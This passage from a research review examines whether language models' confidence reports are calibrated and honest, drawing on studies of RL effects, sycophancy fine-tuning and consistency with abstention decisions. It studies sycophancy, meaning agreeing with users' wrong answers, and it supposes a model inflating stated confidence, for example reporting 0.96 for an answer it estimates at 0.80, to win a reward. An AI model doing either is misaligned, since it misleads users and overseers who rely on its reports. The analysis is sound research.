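Their confidence score is higher when the model's probability is concentrated on fewer candidate tokens. Before the model reasoned, they calculated the score for the first token of its reply and tested whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They counted a problem as solved if the model's most common sampled answer was right. After the model reasoned, they averaged the score over each whole solution, kept the 10% of solutions with the highest scores, and took the most common answer among those.

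| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distilled | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the worst AUROC before reasoning and the most useful confidence after it. An evaluator who tested at only one of these points could conclude that the training had either ruined the model's confidence or improved it.

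The AUROC of 0.320 is well below the 0.5 expected from random scores. On all four sets of problems, the model tended to be more confident on problems that it went on to get wrong. Reversing the order of the scores would give an AUROC of 0.680, which is better than the instruction-tuned model's 0.594. As with the reporter with swapped labels, the scores still carried information about correctness. Relabeling could in principle repair them, but only with a method that can reverse their order, which temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't do. The developer would also first need graded answers to discover that the order was reversed.

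The first token of a worked solution usually begins an explanation and doesn't commit the model to an answer, so this is an indirect measure of how hard the model will find a problem. That fits Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that a model often can't predict its final answer before working it out. Li and colleagues found that within solutions, after reinforcement learning, confidence was a poor guide to correctness until the model had settled on an approach, and then became informative. In the distilled version, early confidence was useful, but later in the solution wrong attempts could have higher confidence than right ones.

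Filtering solutions after reasoning compares different attempts at the same problem, whereas the AUROC before reasoning compares different problems, so a model that improves on one may not improve on the other. The improvement from filtering is also uncertain, because most of the 5.4-point gain came from two editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition with only 30 problems each time. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7% on the 2025 edition but didn't change on a set of easier contest problems.

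The study can't show whether reinforcement learning harmed or improved reliability at either point. Its confidence score is not a probability, so a given score has no accuracy rate it should match. A developer would have to convert the scores to probabilities before measuring calibration.

### An attempt to induce overconfidence through flattery

Human feedback might also harm calibration by rewarding sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to isolate this effect with an exaggerated reward. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on prompts that contained a wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with the answer, lost 1 for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could earn up to 0.5 more for words that expressed certainty. For comparison, Sahoo trained a second version on 3,000 trivia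 questions with correct answers.

Sahoo then tested all three versions on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, using the probabilities of the four lettered options as the measure of confidence.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 |

ECE rose by 0.006. Even if the training had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about 38% of such comparisons, so these results don't show the collapse mentioned in the paper's title. Sahoo acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and suggests that longer training might have a stronger effect.

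The experiment was also a weak test of the idea. Before training, the model already corrected the wrong answers in two of three sampled conversations, which Sahoo attributes to earlier instruction tuning. If so, the comparison did not start from a true base model. The training also rewarded confident wording in conversations that contained a wrong answer, while the test measured option probabilities on exam questions. The training could have made the model's statements more confident without affecting those probabilities.

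Sahoo next applied matrix scaling, which recalculates each option's probability from the probabilities of all four. It reduced the sycophantic version's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042 on the 800 questions not used to fit it. The version trained on correct answers ended at 0.037, and Sahoo interprets the difference as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward. But with 800 answers in 11 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance. The original model ended at 0.060, which is worse than the sycophantic version.

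Matrix scaling can change which option has the highest probability, as well as how confident the model is in it. It raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points across the three versions, so its success doesn't show that the original errors were purely errors of reliability. Sahoo reports no AUROC or resolution term, so any effect on the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is unknown.

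## Does a good score show that the model reports what it believes?

All the measures described so far compare confidence reports with outcomes. A report is calibrated if it matches those outcomes on average, and honest if it matches the model's own estimate of its chances of being right. "Honest" meant both in the theory of proper scoring, because that theory assumed the model's estimate was correct for the information it had. But a real model's estimate can be wrong, and the number it reports may not come from that estimate.

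Suppose the inflated reporter is faithfully reporting its own estimates, which are 0.99 for easy answers and 0.85 for hard ones. Its expected Brier score under those estimates is 0.069, but its actual score is 0.200. It would have scored better, 0.1875, by reporting 0.75 every time, even though 0.75 matches neither estimate. A proper scoring rule still favors honest reporting here, because under the model's own estimates a constant 0.75 has a worse expected score of 0.103. But an evaluator who sees only reports and outcomes can't distinguish this model from one that has better estimates and inflates them.

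### Calibration without self-knowledge

A report can also be calibrated without using the model's estimate. Suppose the 50 hard questions are all about events before 1900 and the 50 easy ones aren't. A rule that assigns 0.60 to the pre-1900 questions and 0.90 to the rest matches the honest reporter's numbers exactly, so it also has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 and a Brier score of 0.165. A person could apply this rule without seeing the model or its answers, and a model could learn it from graded examples.

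Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a reporter of this kind. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random success rate between 0 and 1 and drew ten answers to each. The reporter always gave the question's success rate as its confidence, so right and wrong answers to the same question got the same confidence. It still had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

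The wording of real questions does contain signs of difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues compared hidden-state probes with a simple classifier that used only the words in the question. Both predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree more than usual. At the first layer (step of the network's calculation) where the probe became informative, it did not beat the word classifier in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set. The best probe across all layers beat the classifier in all 11, so the questions' wording did not fully explain the probes' performance.

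It is also unclear what should count as a model's own estimate. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses when it keeps or drops a conclusion, and the information available when it judges whether that conclusion is justified. These can differ. The hidden-state probes that outscored stated confidence show that a model contains information about its errors, but not that the model uses it. A model could also act on information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, and then there would be no single answer to what the model believes.

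### Does the model abstain when its own number says it should?

If a stated number is the model's working estimate, it should agree with the model's decisions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by having ten models answer questions with a penalty of λ points per error, raising λ as high as 100. The prompt stated the penalty and asked for a confidence, but left the model to work out the threshold above which answering is worthwhile. That threshold is λ/(1+λ), or 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

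The models abstained only slightly more often as the penalty rose. The table shows results for five of the models on 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last two columns divide the points by 1 + λ so that the largest penalties don't dominate the averages.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Points per question | Points if a program had applied the threshold |
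|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

All five models would have lost less if they had used their own reported confidence to decide whether to abstain. Telling them to do so changed almost nothing.

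These mismatches show that the stated number did not control the decision. The number may not be the model's estimate, or the model may have an estimate but fail to turn the penalty into a threshold. Moon's experiment supports the second explanation for small models, which mostly ignored the threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real estimate might fit its decisions better than its stated one does, and one of their results is consistent with this. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano reported 81% confidence on average but was right much more often. At high penalties, only 2% of its decisions fitted its stated confidence, yet it scored slightly more by answering than it would have by following those numbers.

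A good match between a model's stated confidence and its decisions about whether to answer isn't evidence of honesty either. The two most consistent models in the table are severely overconfident, and a model that always answers will look consistent if it reports confidence close to 100%. At a penalty of 10, the always-certain reporter would be perfectly consistent and lose 175 points on its 100 answers.

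*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides the main evidence on the other side. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions with no way to abstain, while the researchers recorded its answer probabilities. When it could abstain on the same questions, those probabilities predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. Stated confidence, collected separately, also helped predict abstention in all four models studied, even after controlling for answer probability.

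The researchers then altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B while it answered new questions. They added or subtracted the difference between its average hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push toward high confidence, so a quantity inside the model affects whether it abstains. But the researchers had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The intervention may therefore have changed the model's tendency to abstain without changing any estimate of whether its answer was right.

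The two studies' findings are compatible, because a model can abstain more often when its confidence is low and still fail to raise its confidence threshold for answering when the penalty for errors increases.

### Can a model predict its own errors better than other models can?

If a model's confidence report draws on self-knowledge, it should predict that model's errors better than another model's report does. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and separately had them answer the questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions where one model said yes and the other said no, and checked whether the one that said yes did better. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the average was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad problems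 and 0.072 for a second set of mathematics problems.

Some of this small effect can arise without knowledge of particular questions. A weak model that always answers no when asked whether it can solve a problem will look well informed next to a strong model that always answers yes. Among pairs of models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except the second mathematics set. On that set, it came from pairs of a reasoning model and an ordinary one, because the reasoning models often solved the problem before reporting whether they could.

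Moran and Whiting asked selected models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a confidence score. The table gives the AUROC for predicting each model's correctness from its own score, from the average answer across all the models, and from a simple classifier given only the question.

| Benchmark | Model | Own score | Average of all models | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
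| LegalBench (law) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 |
| MathBench (mathematics) | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 |
| MMLU-Pro (exams) | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| SciCode (programming) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 |
| OmniMath (olympiad problems) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 |

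The average of all the models was the better predictor in six of the seven rows. That doesn't prove that the models have no private information, because averaging 20 reports cancels out many individual mistakes. The yes-or-no format also discards information, as thresholded accuracy does. Two models with estimates of 0.6 and 0.95 may both answer yes, which would hide the difference between them.

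Other studies looked for private information by training predictors of correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict Llama3-70B's correctness on exam questions better than Llama3-70B itself did. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A probe on a model's own hidden states was generally no better at predicting its correctness than a probe on another model's. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's correctness usually predicted the other's too. On questions that only one of the two models got right, the probe on a model's own hidden states was about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

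Models therefore have some private information in factual recall, although their stated confidence may not convey it. A model can fail a cross-model test without being dishonest. A student who says "I'll probably get this wrong, because everyone does" may be sincere. The test measures whether a report contains information specific to the model, and provides little evidence about whether the model reports its estimate faithfully.

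### Does it matter whose answer it is?

The same answer is equally likely to be right whether the model or the user gives it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models exam questions with an answer already filled in, either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The table shows how many percentage points confidence rose when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

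| Confidence from | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when judging the answer | +15.8 | +7.6 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 | +11.2 |
| Label from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +22.2 |

The effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. It also appeared for mathematics problems and for questions without listed answer options. A tendency to flatter users would have produced the opposite result.

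In ordinary use, some increase could be reasonable, because the fact that a model chose an answer suggests that it found the answer likely. But here the researchers placed all four options in the model's turn, one after another, including those it would not have chosen. The placement therefore carried no information about which option was right, and ECE was 0.10 to 0.26 worse when the answer appeared to be the model's own. (The wording also changed slightly in some versions, for example from "the answer" to "your answer".)

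The same data can be checked without an answer key. Only one of the four options can be right, so coherent estimates of their probabilities would add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This lowers the reported confidence and improves calibration, but it doesn't show that the model believes the lower number. Their test shows that the report depends on who seems to have given the answer, which is irrelevant to whether the answer is correct. It can't show whether the model's underlying estimate changes too.

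### Does confidence change only when the meaning does?

If a model is reporting a stable estimate, its stated confidence should stay the same when the evaluator rephrases the request, and should usually change when the answer does. Xia and colleagues tested both on nine models, including GPT-4o, with four sets of factual questions. They asked for confidence in seven ways, such as a percentage, a number from 0 to 10, or a phrase like "highly likely". They measured robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of the resulting numbers. Stated confidence scored 0.904, meaning it typically varied by about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.728 for random numbers.

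To measure sensitivity, the researchers sampled several answers to each question and checked whether confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence scored 0.065, below the 0.091 for random numbers, while answer probability scored 0.194. Mistral's large model, for example, gave 95% confidence to both "drama" and "reggae" as the genre of the sitcom *Amen*.

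The comparison with random numbers is less damning than it sounds. The sensitivity measure counts the size of a gap but ignores its direction, so noise raises it. It is also low for numbers that stay within a narrow range, even for good reason. Rescaling the answer probabilities to match outcomes kept their order and improved their average Brier score from 0.287 to 0.239, but cut their sensitivity from 0.194 to 0.045. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's model did beat the random baseline with stated confidence, but the six smaller or weaker models did not.

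Ghosh and colleagues set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between any two of three formats before testing their Qwen2.5 models. The formats were the numbers and labels described earlier and a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and passing scored 0. The correlation between numbers and labels fell far short of the minimum, and the correlation with the choice to answer was −0.069 for numbers and 0.247 for labels. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had reported at least 90% confidence, even though this scoring favors answering at any confidence above 67%.

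Part of the problem is that most of the numbers were too close together to rank well, and the test covered only one family of small models. Still, if two requests for the same confidence produce very different numbers, they can't both be faithful reports of one fixed estimate. The test doesn't show which number is wrong, and passing it wouldn't prove honesty, since the base-rate reporter would have perfect robustness.

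### When does the source of the number matter?

As long as future questions resemble those in the test and nothing changes how the model produces its reports, users need calibrated numbers, whatever their source. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer would do equally well with the honest reporter or the rule based on dates, whatever cut-off they used. Users also benefit from recalibration, even though it replaces the model's own number.

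A change of subject can break the first condition. Suppose the model moves to a field where it knows the older material better, so it gets 90% of questions about events before 1900 right and 60% of the others. The date rule now gives 0.60 to the easy answers and 0.90 to the hard ones. Its Brier score rises from 0.165 to 0.255, which is worse than reporting 0.75 every time. A report that drew on whether the model had recalled the answer could have adjusted. In practice, confidence that developers have trained or recalibrated on one set of questions often does worse on others. Even an honest report can fail on unfamiliar material, because the model's own estimate can be wrong there. The problem is most serious where nobody has an answer key, because an evaluator then can't measure calibration and has to assume that the method that produced the numbers elsewhere still works.

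Changing the incentives can break the second condition. If a developer starts rewarding only answers reported above 0.95, a model can gain by reporting 0.96 for an answer it estimates at 0.80. Its earlier calibration score doesn't show whether it will. Wang and colleagues found that average stated confidence hardly moved as the penalty given in the prompt rose. Honest reports would stay steady in this way, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right. But so would the reports of a model that habitually writes "90%", and a penalty in a prompt is a much weaker incentive than a reward in training.

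Training a model until its decisions agree with its confidence reports wouldn't show that it reports what it believes. Agolli warns that rewarding agreement might improve the model's reasoning, or might only teach the model to approve, in its self-assessments, whatever conclusions it keeps.
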